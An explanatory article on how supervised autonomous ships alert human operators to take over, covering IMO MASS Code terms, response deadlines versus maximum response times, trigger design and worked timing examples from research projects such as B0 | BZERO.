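# Requests to intervene and response deadlines on supervised autonomous ships

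## How an autonomous ship asks a person to take over

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of people. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code adopted in 2026 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It can cover a cargo ship whose officers leave the bridge empty at night, as well as a ship with nobody on board. The automation on these ships chooses control actions by itself only under specified conditions. Outside those conditions, a person has to take over and needs to be told beforehand. The alert that asks them to take over is called a request to intervene.

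Every such ship has a human supervisor. IMO wants one master to be responsible for the ship at any time, whatever the automation is doing. That master may work on board or in a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. *Learning to Swim*, a paper on the operating limits of autonomous ships, describes a project called B0 | BZERO that aims to let a crewed ship sail for eight hours without anyone keeping watch on the bridge.

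One operator ashore may look after several ships. In MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that began in 2012, each operator monitored six ships from one workstation, according to Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*. The number of ships affects how quickly an operator can respond, because an operator who is busy with one ship has to break off before turning to another. IMO notes that if a centre has approval to control one ship and its owner adds a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed.

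### Why ships share control with people

Carmakers have concentrated on vehicles that need no human in the loop, while the maritime industry largely expects people and automation to share the work. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, offer several reasons for the difference. A large ship is expensive and can do a lot of damage, so paying people ashore to watch over it is easier to justify. Most merchant ships also move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives a person time to understand the situation. Human help is also useful around other ships, because engineers can model wind, visibility and the position of rocks but generally cannot know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complicated encounter, and acting on a prediction may be too risky.

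Automation is also simpler to build if a person handles the cases that are hard to automate, because it does not have to cope with everything. Fjørtoft and Rødseth think this may be why autonomous ships are more likely than autonomous cars, at least in mixed traffic.

*Who will be first* (Rødseth, 2022), a set of slides comparing the car and shipping industries, gives reaction times of 2 seconds for a car and 12 minutes for a ship's crew, with obstacle detection ranges of 50 and 6,000 metres. These times probably describe how long people have to respond, not how fast they react. Dividing range by time gives 90 km/h for the car and about 16 knots for the ship. Both are ordinary speeds, so a ship has roughly 12 minutes before it reaches a stationary object at the edge of its detection range. If the object is another ship approaching head-on at the same speed, the time drops to 6 minutes.

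The slow pace also has a drawback. Voyages last days or weeks, and for most of that time the ship needs little attention, as *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (2023) points out. So when the automation calls a person for help, that person may be asleep, in another room or busy with a different ship.

### What the ship can handle, and what it cannot

Four terms from the IMO code describe where the limits lie. They are easiest to follow with an example.

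A small coastal cargo ship might track other vessels by radar and identify them with a camera. The identification function has an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a particular system or function works as intended. For identification, these conditions include daylight or good lighting, clear air and a working camera. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, a description of what the complete system can and cannot do. The envelope covers the sailing area, traffic and weather, and specifies which tasks are assigned to people and which to automation.

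If the camera fails, the identifying function is outside its operational design domain. The ship may still be inside its envelope, because the designers foresaw this failure and showed that the ship can continue safely on radar alone in open water with few vessels nearby. IMO calls this a *degraded state*, meaning a deviation from normal operation that could lead to something worse but has not yet done so. The operator should get an alert about the camera, but nobody has to take control.

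An hour later the ship approaches a busy fishing ground. Under the envelope, the operator is responsible for navigation in dense traffic when a camera is unavailable, so the automation sends a request to intervene. If the operator takes over in time, the ship is still inside its envelope, because the envelope includes the operator's work. If nobody takes over, the ship can no longer stay inside its envelope and must enter a *fallback state*, predefined for this case, such as stopping and holding position. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in what IMO calls an unsafe state.

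The ship therefore issues a request to intervene when it reaches the limit of the automation, which should happen well before it reaches the limit of the whole system. Some older papers use "operational design domain" for the whole ship, which blurs the two limits, and use "minimum risk condition" for the fallback state.

### One request from start to finish

Rødseth and colleagues describe a simple controller that keeps steering the ship while it waits for an operator to respond. The controller monitors traffic as it navigates. If the traffic becomes too dense, it sends a request to the remote operations centre and switches to a waiting mode. It leaves that mode when the operator takes control, or when time runs out and it has to start the fallback.

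The table shows the request from the fishing ground through that waiting mode. The times are invented and apply to an operator ashore who is busy with another ship when the alert arrives. For this situation, the operating company has established that an operator needs at most 6 minutes, and the designers have established that the automation can keep the ship safe for at least 10.

| Time from request (min:s) | Event |
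|---|---|
| Shortly before 0:00 | **Limit recognised.** The automation predicts that the traffic ahead will exceed what it can handle. |
| 0:00 | **Alert sent.** Both times start to run. |
| 0:20 | **Alert noticed.** |
| 1:00 | **Controls reached.** The operator is at the workstation for this ship. |
| 3:30 | **Situation understood.** |
| 4:00 | **Decision made.** The operator is ready to act. |
| 4:15 | **Control taken.** The automation stops steering. |
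| 5:30 | **Ship responds.** The new course becomes visible on radar. |
| 6:00 | *Maximum response time (T_MR).* Even the slowest operator should be ready by now. |
| 10:00 | *Response deadline (T_DL).* With nobody in control, the automation would have to start the fallback. |

Understanding the situation takes the longest in this example. An operator who has just sat down lacks situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding its significance and anticipating what will happen next. Reaching the controls takes 40 seconds here and would take much longer for an officer asleep in a cabin. The operator ashore doesn't have to run through the ship, but has to work out the whole situation from screens.

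The *maximum response time* is the longest time the operator will need, in a given operating situation, to reach the controls, gain situational awareness and be ready to act. It doesn't change with how long one operator takes on one occasion, so the maximum is still 6 minutes even though the operator in the table needed 4.

The *response deadline* is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe in that same situation. Fjørtoft and Rødseth place its end at the moment when the automation has to start a fallback procedure, which must be early enough for the procedure to work, since a ship needs time and distance to stop. The deadline must also leave enough time before an accident for the operator's own manoeuvre, because the maximum response time ends when the operator is ready to act, before they have taken control and the ship has responded to the helm.

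Fjørtoft and Rødseth count the deadline from when the automation detects a potential problem, but the response time from when it warns the operator. If the automation spends 30 seconds confirming the problem before it sends the alert, the operator has 30 seconds less to respond. Counting both times from the request, as in the table, removes the mismatch.

### The basic condition

With both times defined, the requirement for safe operation is short:

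T_DL > T_MR

The automation must be able to keep the ship safe for longer than the operator needs to get ready. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl proposed this condition in their 2021 paper, building on a version Fjørtoft and Rødseth published in 2020. The condition holds in the fishing-ground example, with 4 minutes to spare.

The condition compares the longest time an operator might need with the shortest time the automation might last. Comparing averages would not guarantee that the operator can take over in time. Suppose operators need 4 minutes on average and the automation lasts 10 minutes on average. An operator who needs 8 minutes could still face a situation where the automation lasts only 7.

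The response deadline also determines what people on board or ashore are free to do. Rødseth and colleagues suggest about 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep and has to gather at the controls, and about 1 minute for someone who is awake and doing another task. If the automation can guarantee 10 minutes, the person who is awake can carry on with the other task, but the crew cannot all go to bed. The staffing needed can change during a voyage, so the bridge might be empty on a calm night at sea and fully staffed in port.

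Those figures were offered as rough indications, and they have changed over time. In 2020 Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggested less than 10 minutes for an operator who is somewhere else and possibly sleeping, which is half the later figure for much the same case. Anyone who sets a real deadline needs better numbers. IMO asks that the crew or remote operator get "ample time" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility, but it doesn't specify how many minutes that is. The condition is one way to work out how much time is ample for a particular ship.

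The condition can be applied only if the response deadline, T_DL, is known. Rødseth and colleagues call automation *constrained* if it can calculate its own response deadline and alert the operator that far ahead, and *partial* if it can keep control for a while but cannot calculate for how long. Partial automation provides no T_DL, so operators have to judge for themselves how long they can stay away from the controls.

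### Where the terms come from

The phrase "request to intervene" comes from the car industry. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, uses it for an alert that tells the user of a Level 3 car to take over promptly. A Level 3 car does all the driving within its operational design domain, but it relies on a user who is ready to step in. After sending the request, the car can go on driving for "at least several seconds". In one of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car sends the request and slows down while the user gets ready.

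J3016's request to intervene assumes a user who is ready and receptive, typically in the driver's seat. Ships needed a less strict arrangement. In *Characterization of Autonomy in Merchant Ships*, Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem (2018) proposed building a framework for ships on J3016 and extending it where ships differ from cars, for instance in the length of their voyages.

The two time measures grew out of a single one. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) used an "operator command latency", the longest time an operator could take before the ship automatically went into a fallback state. It also tested the automation by requiring that any situation that needed an operator stay safe for longer than this latency without anyone acting. The 2020 and 2021 papers gave the operator and the automation separate measures, so a company can study its operators, a designer can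 analyse the automation, and the two can then compare results.

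## Deciding what should trigger a request

In the fishing-ground example, the automation predicted that the traffic ahead would soon exceed what it could handle, and sent a request. If that prediction comes late, the operator has less time to respond. If it never comes, the automation sends no request, and neither the response time nor the deadline starts to run.

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 of the IMO code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should work within its operational design domain and be able to detect whether its current state falls within that domain. Designers therefore have to specify the domain's limits, including the maximum wind speed and wave height, and list the malfunctions they can reasonably foresee.

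Paragraph 13.4.1 gives examples of the alerts that should follow. One is for when a system critical to the ship's operation "exceeds or is about to exceed" its design domain. Others are for equipment failures, including the loss of a backup, and for when the ship detects that it needs to enter a fallback state. Some of these alerts, like the one about the broken camera, only inform the operator, while others are requests to intervene.

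The words "about to" matter most to an operator who has to take over, because an alert sent after the limit has passed leaves no time to prepare. IMO doesn't specify how many minutes "about to" means. It asks navigation systems to keep predicting how the situation will develop, but how far ahead they can predict depends on the kind of limit the ship is approaching.

### Limits that are already in the voyage plan

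Some limits, such as a busy strait, are visible on the chart before the ship leaves port. The B0 | BZERO project, with its watch-free bridge, handles these in the voyage plan. According to *Learning to Swim*, route planners label each phase of the voyage as autonomy-capable or autonomy-incapable and attach the labels to waypoints. The project counts an area as autonomy-incapable if it is shallow or dangerous, if a shore station manages traffic there, or if bad weather is forecast. The officer has to take over at least 12 minutes before the ship enters such an area, even if everything is working.

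At 16 knots, a ship covers a little over 3 nautical miles in 12 minutes. The notice before a strait doesn't have to be 12 minutes, because the ship's position, speed and route give its arrival time hours ahead. The company can therefore choose a notice period to suit the person. Twelve minutes may be enough for an officer who is awake nearby. It is too short for a sleeping crew if they need the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues suggest, but the ship could call them earlier, or they could set an alarm. The arrival time is reliable only while the ship keeps to its schedule. B0 | BZERO also requires the officer to take over if the estimated arrival at the next waypoint differs from the schedule by 15 minutes or more.

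Some exits, such as those caused by a radar failure or unforecast fog, can't be scheduled. The automation detects the problem when its sensors show a change, and the operator has only the remaining time to respond. So while the automation is steering, someone must always be able to respond within the deadline for a sudden exit, even if the next scheduled one is six hours away.

Fishing grounds are only partly predictable. Planners know where they are, but not whether boats will be there on a given day. If planners label a ground autonomy-incapable, they can schedule the request in advance rather than risk surprising the officer, but the officer will sometimes come to the bridge when no boats are there.

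The project kept this division when it put its navigation system on a test ship. *Ship without a helmsman* (2023), a report by Fraunhofer CML, the German research centre that developed the system, describes an officer taking over when the watch-free period ends, for example at a port call. If an unclear situation arises before then, the system calls the officer to come and assess it.

### Limits that a sensor can measure

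The simplest trigger for a sudden exit is a measurement that crosses a limit. B0 | BZERO drew up 15 such factors, starting from a literature search and then refining the list with six project partners through a questionnaire and two workshops. This selection shows how the project wrote its operating limits as parameters:

| What the system monitors | Default limit | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
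| Wind | Beaufort 8 (a gale) or more | Takes over |
| Water under the keel | 50 m or less | Takes over |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", still to be defined | Takes over |
| Essential equipment | Any one of 12 systems fails | Takes over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluates |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluates |
| Close approach, own ship must give way | Within 1.5 nautical miles, in 12 minutes or less | Evaluates |
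| Close approach, other ship must give way | Within 1.5 nautical miles, in 15 minutes or less | Evaluates |
| Radar contact with another ship | Lost within 12 nautical miles, with no radio identification data | Evaluates |

An officer who *evaluates* comes to the bridge, looks at the situation and decides who should steer. In a close approach, the officer can pick one of the manoeuvres the system offers and leave the system in control, but this option isn't available in a gale.

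How much warning a measured limit gives depends on the gap between the trigger and the point where the automation can no longer cope, and on how fast conditions are changing:

warning time = (trigger value − true limit) ÷ rate of change

Suppose the automation can cope with visibility down to 2 nautical miles and sends its request at 3. If visibility falls by 0.1 nautical miles a minute, the operator has 10 minutes. If it falls twice as fast, the operator has 5, which is less than the 6 minutes the operator in the fishing-ground example might need. If the automation waited until 2 nautical miles to send the request, the operator would have no warning.

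So the designer needs to know the true limit as well as the trigger. In 2021, the true limit was not yet known for every factor in B0 | BZERO. *Learning to Swim* says the limits were based more on what people can handle than on what the system can, and that testing was expected to shift them. The ship may well be able to steer itself in winds above Beaufort 8, but until someone tests this, nobody can say how much time the trigger allows for a response.

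Traffic can give more notice because other ships are visible from far away. *Learning to Swim* suggests counting ships within 12 nautical miles. Two ships approaching head-on from that distance at 16 knots each take about 22 minutes to meet, so the automation can often detect heavy traffic as it builds. The threshold for heavy traffic is harder to set. The proposed scale runs from fewer than 5 ships to more than 200, and the project left "heavy traffic" undefined until tests could show how many ships the system can handle.

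Some conditions are also hard to measure. The project had a limit for visibility but no settled way of measuring it. It gave 6 metres as a safe operating height for waves. Its list of triggers, however, uses the ship's roll and pitch, which instruments on board can measure directly. In its stability requirements, IMO similarly asks for an alert when the ship's motions exceed set thresholds, and for the system to suggest a remedy if the approved voyage plan may push the ship past its stability limits.

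### Failures of equipment and of the link to shore

Failures usually come without warning, so the operator has time to respond only if the remaining equipment can keep the ship within its limits. If a ship has two radars and one fails, it can carry on, and the operator learns that the next failure will be serious. This is presumably why IMO lists loss of redundancy as an example of an alert. If the ship has only one radar, the same failure could put it outside its limits at once.

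B0 | BZERO treats all 12 systems on its list alike. The officer must take over if the steering gear fails or the ship loses AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. This rule is simple and cautious, but the two failures leave the officer very different amounts of time to respond. A ship without AIS can still track others by radar, while a ship without steering may have to stop. A single response deadline for "equipment failure" would have to be short enough for the most urgent failure.

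The link to a remote operations centre is a special case because the request has to travel over it. Once the link is lost, the centre has to detect the loss itself, and the ship has to operate without help from shore. IMO asks for the link's performance to be monitored against stated requirements, with measures for a weakening connection as well as a lost one. A weakening link can give some warning if the ship sends its request while messages still get through. Gaps in coverage along the route are easier to handle because planners can treat them like a strait and have someone in control, or a fallback ready, before the ship gets there.

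### When the planner finds no acceptable manoeuvre

Other triggers come from the automation's own decision-making. B0 | BZERO's operational envelope includes thresholds for decision-making as well as for navigation, the environment and the state of the ship, according to *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition* (2025).

The clearest trigger for a request is a collision-avoidance planner finding no acceptable option. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type of planner that simulates a set of possible courses and speeds and scores each one for collision risk, breaches of the international collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre. One option will always score best, even if all are bad, so the designer has to set a minimum standard. The automation sends a request when no option meets it.

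Christensen and colleagues use a similar standard on a 5-metre research vessel, in a module that runs after another alert has gone out. Each possible path must lie entirely on water and keep a set distance from anything else in the camera image. If no path qualifies, the vessel holds its position and notifies the remote operations centre.

A request triggered when the planner finds no acceptable manoeuvre can't give more warning than the planner's look-ahead time, and it will often give less. Options disappear as ships get closer, so a planner that has one acceptable manoeuvre now may have none a minute later. The operator then has to find a solution that the software couldn't. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists this as a separate scenario, in which the system detects the hazard but proposes no solution and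 a person has to act manually.

It makes sense to call the officer earlier, while there are still good manoeuvres to choose from. The close-approach limits in the B0 | BZERO table do this based on how near another ship will pass and how soon. The officer can then arrive with up to 12 or 15 minutes left and suggestions on the screen.

### Scenes the system cannot interpret

All of these triggers depend on someone having anticipated the problem. A buoy flying a diver's flag, for example, may appear on radar as a small object that is easy to steer around, but the flag means that people are underwater nearby. A system that considers only positions and distances could pass too close to them without crossing any of its limits.

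Christensen and colleagues tested a monitor for scenes like this. It works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, summarises the camera image in one sentence about what matters for navigation.
2. A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares those numbers with the ones for 1,000 ordinary scenes. If even the closest match is too different, it raises an alert.

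The monitor flags any scene unlike those in its collection, without having to identify what is wrong. The researchers tested it on 100 ordinary scenes and 10 unusual ones, which they made by editing images and which included a burning dock and floating containers. It flagged all 10 unusual scenes and about 4% of the ordinary ones. Flagging all 10 is encouraging, but a monitor that misses one unusual scene in ten on average could easily do the same.

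The monitor checks an image every one to two seconds, so if 4% of ordinary images set it off, it would produce 72 to 144 false alarms an hour. Many would come in clusters because consecutive images look alike, but no operator could work with a request for each cluster. The automation could wait for several flagged images in a row before sending a request, but each extra image would delay the request by another second or two.

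There may be little time to respond, because the camera has to be close enough to show what the object is. If that happens at 100 metres, the research vessel, at its normal 2 knots, would take more than a minute and a half to reach the object. A ship at 16 knots would take 12 seconds, which is far too little time for an operator ashore. Christensen and colleagues therefore use a vision-language model to choose a cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow until a person takes control.

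### An experiment with one to two minutes' notice

Early warnings are also less reliable, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. In a 2024 simulator experiment in Norway, the system notified a supervisor when it detected a possible conflict with other ships, then waited one to two minutes before acting. The researchers chose this window because much earlier notice would have meant more false and missed alarms.

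Seven second-year deck officers each went through the same eight scenarios in random order, making 56 runs. The researchers set the scenarios in Storfjorden, a fjord 3 to 4 nautical miles wide, and based them on real traffic around a ferry crossing there. After the notification, each officer came onto the simulated bridge, saw the system's planned manoeuvre on a chart, and could let it go ahead or take control. Some of the plans were poor or dangerous, and independent experts judged that the officers should have intervened in half of the runs.

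The seven officers did well when the traffic was simple. In one scenario, all seven correctly intervened. In a more confusing one, where a ferry gave way although the rules didn't require it to, five of them took control unnecessarily. Two of those interventions brought the ship too close to another vessel without the officers realising it. One officer intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, another in only two. How well the officers thought they understood the system's reasoning had no clear connection with how often they were right.

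The experiment tested people rather than the trigger. The researchers had prepared the system's manoeuvres by hand, so the results don't show how often a real system would notify someone at the right moment. The notification was also milder than a request to intervene, and closer to B0 | BZERO's calls for evaluation, since the system would carry out its own plan if the officer did nothing. But the experiment shows that calling a person can make things worse, which matters when deciding how many unnecessary calls to accept.

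### Needless requests and missing ones

A trigger can go wrong by requesting help when the automation would have handled the situation, or by failing to request help when the automation cannot handle it.

When an operator has six ships, a needless request from one takes attention away from the other five. An operator who has answered many needless requests may also take the next one less seriously. IMO wants alert systems designed to keep the number of alerts down, especially high-priority ones. And as the simulator runs showed, an operator who answers a request may replace a good plan with a bad one.

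A missing request is usually worse. The condition T_DL > T_MR compares two times that both start with the request, so it offers no protection if no request is made. The only human safeguard left is an operator-initiated takeover, in which the operator notices the problem unprompted and steps in. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists one scenario in which only the operator detects the hazard and another in which the hazard goes unnoticed.

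Which of these happens depends largely on whether anyone is watching, and on a watch-free bridge probably nobody is. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch* (2021), also from B0 | BZERO, explains that the officer can leave the bridge and do other work because the system detects when it leaves its design domain. The officer isn't responsible for supervising the system inside that domain. A remote operator on standby for requests is in much the same position. People become less likely to notice a missing request as the requests give them more freedom to do other things.

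One safeguard is a second monitor that can detect problems the first one misses. For stability systems, IMO asks that an independent function or a person be able to supervise the system and detect when it fails or performs poorly. Overlapping triggers also help. If the traffic count misses a group of small boats, one of them may still trigger a request by coming within the close-approach limit.

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. In the fog example, raising the trigger from 3 to 4 nautical miles doubles the warning from 10 minutes to 20, or from 5 to 10 if the fog thickens quickly. The operator has enough time in both cases, but also gets a request whenever visibility settles at 3.5 nautical miles. The scene monitor has the same problem. Its designers set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary scenes would exceed it. A higher threshold would produce fewer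 false alarms but might miss a real hazard. Only better sensors or better predictions can reduce both errors.

Warning in stages makes the choice less stark. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, describe four states: normal operation, a first warning in which the ship asks the remote centre for assistance, a call for direct control, and the fallback. The first warning can come early because a false one is less disruptive than an unnecessary takeover. The thresholds still have to be in the right order. In their illustration, the ship leaves normal operation when the wind reaches 10 knots, but the warning state only allows winds below 8. With those limits, a ship in rising wind would skip the first warning. They meant the numbers only as an example, but a real set of limits could contain the same mistake, and it would be easy to miss in a long list.

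Someone also has to decide who may change the thresholds. B0 | BZERO lets the master adjust many of them, because a worrying roll on one ship may be normal on another. *Learning to Swim* acknowledges that this allows for human error. A master tired of being called out for haze might lower the visibility trigger from 3 nautical miles to 2.5. In the fog example, that would cut the warning from 10 minutes to 5, and the response deadline for the old setting would no longer be valid.

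## How long the automation can keep the ship safe

When a master changes a trigger for a request to intervene, someone has to recalculate the response deadline. The deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe, so the designer has to look for the worst case rather than the typical one. The designer also has to decide exactly when safe operation ends, and that choice can change the deadline by several minutes.

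### Two ships meeting head-on

In an illustrative case with invented distances, an autonomous ship and another ship are heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, so they close at 30 knots, or 0.5 nautical miles a minute. The automation sends a request to intervene when they are 6 nautical miles apart.

An operator who takes control can avoid the collision with a firm turn, which has to begin by the time the ships are 2 miles apart. The automatic fallback is slower and has to begin by the time they are 3 miles apart. It eases the ship off its track and then stops it well to one side, because a ship that only stopped would still be in the other ship's path.

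| Event | Distance apart | Time after request |
|---|---|---|
| Automation sends the request | 6 miles | 0 min |
| Last moment to start the automatic fallback | 3 miles | **6 min** |
| Last moment for the operator's turn to begin | 2 miles | 8 min |
| Collision if nobody acts | 0 miles | 12 min |

The response deadline is 6 minutes:

T_DL = (distance at request − distance where the fallback must start) ÷ closing speed = (6 − 3) ÷ 0.5 = 6 minutes

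The operator's deadline has to end when the fallback must start, which here is at 6 minutes, halfway to the collision at 12 minutes. A person could still save the ship at 8 minutes, but if the automation waits that long for an operator who never comes, the ships are 2 miles apart and the fallback no longer works. Whether 6 minutes is enough depends on how quickly the operator can respond.

The deadline is sensitive to the other ship's speed. In this case the fallback has to start 6 minutes before the ships would meet. If the other ship is doing 25 knots instead of 15, they would meet after 9 minutes instead of 12, so the deadline drops from 6 minutes to 3.

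The deadline also depends on the sensors' detection range. With the 6,000-metre range in Rødseth's slides, about 3.2 nautical miles, the automation would detect the other ship roughly half a minute before the fallback had to start, so a 6-minute deadline would be impossible.

### Which kinds of automation have a usable deadline

Rødseth and colleagues sort automation into four degrees according to its response deadline:

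| Degree of automation | Response deadline | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Low | T_DL = 0 | Has to stay at the controls |
| 1: Partial | T_DL > 0, but the automation can't calculate it | Can step away briefly, using their own judgement |
| 2: Constrained | T_DL > t, where t is a time the automation can calculate | Can leave, if they can return and be ready in time |
| 3: Full | T_DL = ∞ | Isn't needed |

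*Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, published in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, gives the example of an automated fjord crossing in good weather and light traffic. The operator may leave the controls for several minutes, but has no known deadline for returning and must judge how long to stay away. If the operator misjudges this, there may be no alert early enough to correct the mistake.

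With constrained automation, the operator doesn't have to guess how long they have to respond to an alert. If the deadline is 10 minutes, they can be away for hours, as long as they can always be back and ready within 10 minutes of an alert.

The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* describes an ordinary autopilot steering through an area with obstacles. An operator has to watch constantly, because the autopilot will hold its course even towards a rock. If the autopilot is connected to an anti-collision radar that gives an alert early enough, the operator can stop watching. The radar doesn't improve the steering, but it lets the ship detect danger in advance. As in the fog example, the warning time comes from the gap between the trigger and the true limit, which is 3 miles in the head-on case.

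Full automation is rarer. Rødseth et al. (2022), in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, conclude that constrained autonomy is the more relevant term for ships today, partly because components eventually fail and someone then has to repair or rescue the ship. Individual functions can come closer to full automation. Fire protection, for instance, may have to work without help for a whole voyage, even if navigation needs an operator several times a day.

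### Adding up the time along each path

The head-on case had only one sequence of events. In practice a situation can get worse in several ways, and the designer has to find the fastest. Fjørtoft and Rødseth propose doing this with a map of the ship's possible states. For every state that could follow the request, the designer estimates the shortest time the ship could spend in it. Adding these times along each path to the fallback gives a total for that path, and the smallest total is the response deadline:

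T_DL = the minimum, over all paths, of the sum of the shortest times along the path

Suppose a ship sends a request because traffic is building up. In one scenario, the traffic takes at least 4 more minutes to become too dense for the automation, which can then hold a safe course for at least 3 minutes, for a total of at least 7. In another, fog comes down after as little as 2 minutes, and the automation can again hold a safe course for at least 3. The deadline is the shorter total, 5 minutes, even if the fog is unlikely.

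Fjørtoft and Rødseth sketch such a map for a ship following a planned track. It has three states, which depend on visibility, how close another ship will pass and how soon. The fallback is to stop the ship completely. They expect the deadline to be shorter in the more serious states, because less time is left. They also expect most paths to have only two or three steps, which keeps the arithmetic manageable, although the designer still has to think of every path. The classification society Lloyd's Register wants the operational envelope to include the transitions between states, which would at least give the designer a written list to start from.

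The method fails if the ship can enter a state of unknown length. Fjørtoft and Rødseth give the example of software based on artificial intelligence, where nobody can say beforehand whether it will find a solution in every case. It might succeed in two seconds or never. There are two ways to deal with this:

- **Set a time limit.** The software may search for, say, 30 seconds. If it has found nothing by then, it alerts the operator. The designer can now put 30 seconds into the sum.
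- **Give the state to the operator.** A person supervises whenever the ship is in that state and steps in if the software fails.

Once the designer has done this for every uncertain state, the automation counts as constrained. The drawback is that it will sometimes hand over problems it could have solved.

A time limit alone may not be enough for software that has learned from examples, because its designers can't state beforehand where its abilities end. The 2018 paper suggests also limiting when the ship may use it, for instance by the number and distance of nearby ships. The accuracy of the estimated times depends on these limits, but the paper says it isn't clear how easily designers can find them.

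### The shortest deadline on the ship

So far the deadline has covered navigation only, but a ship also has to produce power, stay stable and detect fires and flooding. Each function can have its own deadline, and Rødseth and colleagues take the smallest as the deadline for the whole ship:

T_DL = min over j of FDL(M_j, c)

The symbols mean the following:

- **c** is the current state of the ship and its surroundings, written as a list of values such as traffic density, wind and engine condition.
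- **j** is a number that identifies one function, such as navigation.
- **M_j** is the plan for function j. It sets out the tasks involved and whether automation or a person does them in each state.
- **FDL** is the calculation that turns one function's plan and the current state into a deadline for that function.
- **min over j** means taking the smallest result across all the functions.

For each function, exactly one part of the plan must apply in every state in the operational envelope. If two parts applied, the calculation could give two different deadlines, and if none did, it would give no deadline.

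Rødseth and colleagues use energy production, cargo handling and navigation as example functions. The times below are invented and continue the head-on case, with the added problem of an overheating generator:

| Function | Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Energy production | Batteries can take over for at least 25 minutes, with enough left for the fallback | 25 min |
| Cargo handling | Inactive at sea | No limit |
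| Navigation | Another ship approaching head-on | 6 min |
| **Whole ship** | | **6 min** |

Once the other ship has passed, the navigation deadline might rise to 40 minutes. The generator would then set the ship's deadline, at 25 minutes, and the ship would need an engineer. In port, if a person has to operate the cranes directly, the deadline is zero for cargo handling and therefore for the whole ship, however good its navigation is.

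A designer can misuse this rule by calculating each deadline as if everything else were working normally. Suppose the overheating generator leaves less power for stopping, so the fallback in the head-on case must begin at 3.5 miles instead of 3. The navigation deadline is then 5 minutes. A designer who calculated it for a ship with no faults would get 6 minutes, compare that with 25 for the generator, and report a deadline that is a minute too long. The formula uses the full state c for every function to prevent this error.

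A single figure for the shortest deadline suits a ship where one person answers every request. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* notes that different remote operations centres may control different processes. Each centre then also needs the deadline for its own process, because a navigator's 6-minute deadline is of little use to an engineer who has 25 minutes.

### Shallow water, engine failure and a lost link

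The deadline is easier to calculate for a grounding than for a collision because shallow water doesn't move. It depends on the distance to shallow water along the ship's track, the ship's speed, and the room it needs to turn or stop. A ship at 12 knots covers 0.2 nautical miles a minute. If there is a shoal 3 miles ahead and the fallback has to start a mile before it, the deadline is 10 minutes. The designer then has to allow for currents and for errors in the chart or the ship's position. If the ship could be 0.2 miles ahead of its estimated position, the deadline is 9 minutes.

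**Loss of propulsion near a shore** usually leaves more time, because a drifting ship moves slowly. A ship 2 miles from the coast and drifting towards it at 2 knots will run aground in an hour. If the fallback is to anchor, and the last suitable place is half a mile from the shore, the deadline is 45 minutes. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, which contains the MASS Code, calls for anchoring equipment to work automatically or remotely in a fallback state.

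If the water is too deep to anchor, the ship may depend on a tug. If the automation can keep the ship safe for 60 minutes and a tug needs 40 to arrive and take hold, the operator has to call it within 20. The response deadline must therefore leave enough time for the operator's action to work.

All this assumes that the automation still has power. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge* (Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues, 2023), a risk analysis of the B0 | BZERO system, separates a machinery failure, which stops the propulsion, from a blackout, which also shuts down every part of the navigation system. After a blackout, the deadline is zero unless backup power keeps the automation running. The IMO wants the electrical supply to support both normal operation and fallback states.

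**Loss of the link to shore** isn't dangerous in itself if the ship is in open water and everything on board is working. The deadline depends on when the ship will next need an operator. If it will reach a narrow channel in 25 minutes and the fallback must start 5 minutes before that, the ship can carry on alone for 20 minutes. A remote operator can't take over while the link is down, so the link has to return early enough in those 20 minutes for the operator to get ready, unless someone on board can take control. IMO asks that machinery tolerate a lost or weak connection, so that losing the link doesn't stop the engine.

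### When another ship does something unexpected

The main objection to the response deadline is that the people steering other ships are hard to predict, as Rødseth and colleagues themselves point out. Charts, batteries and drift are fairly predictable, but if nobody can know what another ship will do, it is hard to see how the automation can guarantee a minimum time to respond.

Suppose another ship is on course to pass 2 miles clear of the autonomous ship, so the automation does not call the operator. When the ships are 4 miles apart, the other ship turns towards the autonomous ship, and they are soon closing at 0.5 miles a minute. The fallback has to begin by the time they are 3 miles apart, so the operator has 2 minutes to respond, even though every sensor and program worked as intended.

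The estimates by Yildiz and colleagues also suggest that prediction is a weak point. The estimated probability of failure is about 2.5% for predicting trajectories in collision avoidance and about 0.02% for detecting objects. The software figures are rough because they come from preliminary tests and expert opinion, but a hundredfold difference is hard to explain by imprecision alone.

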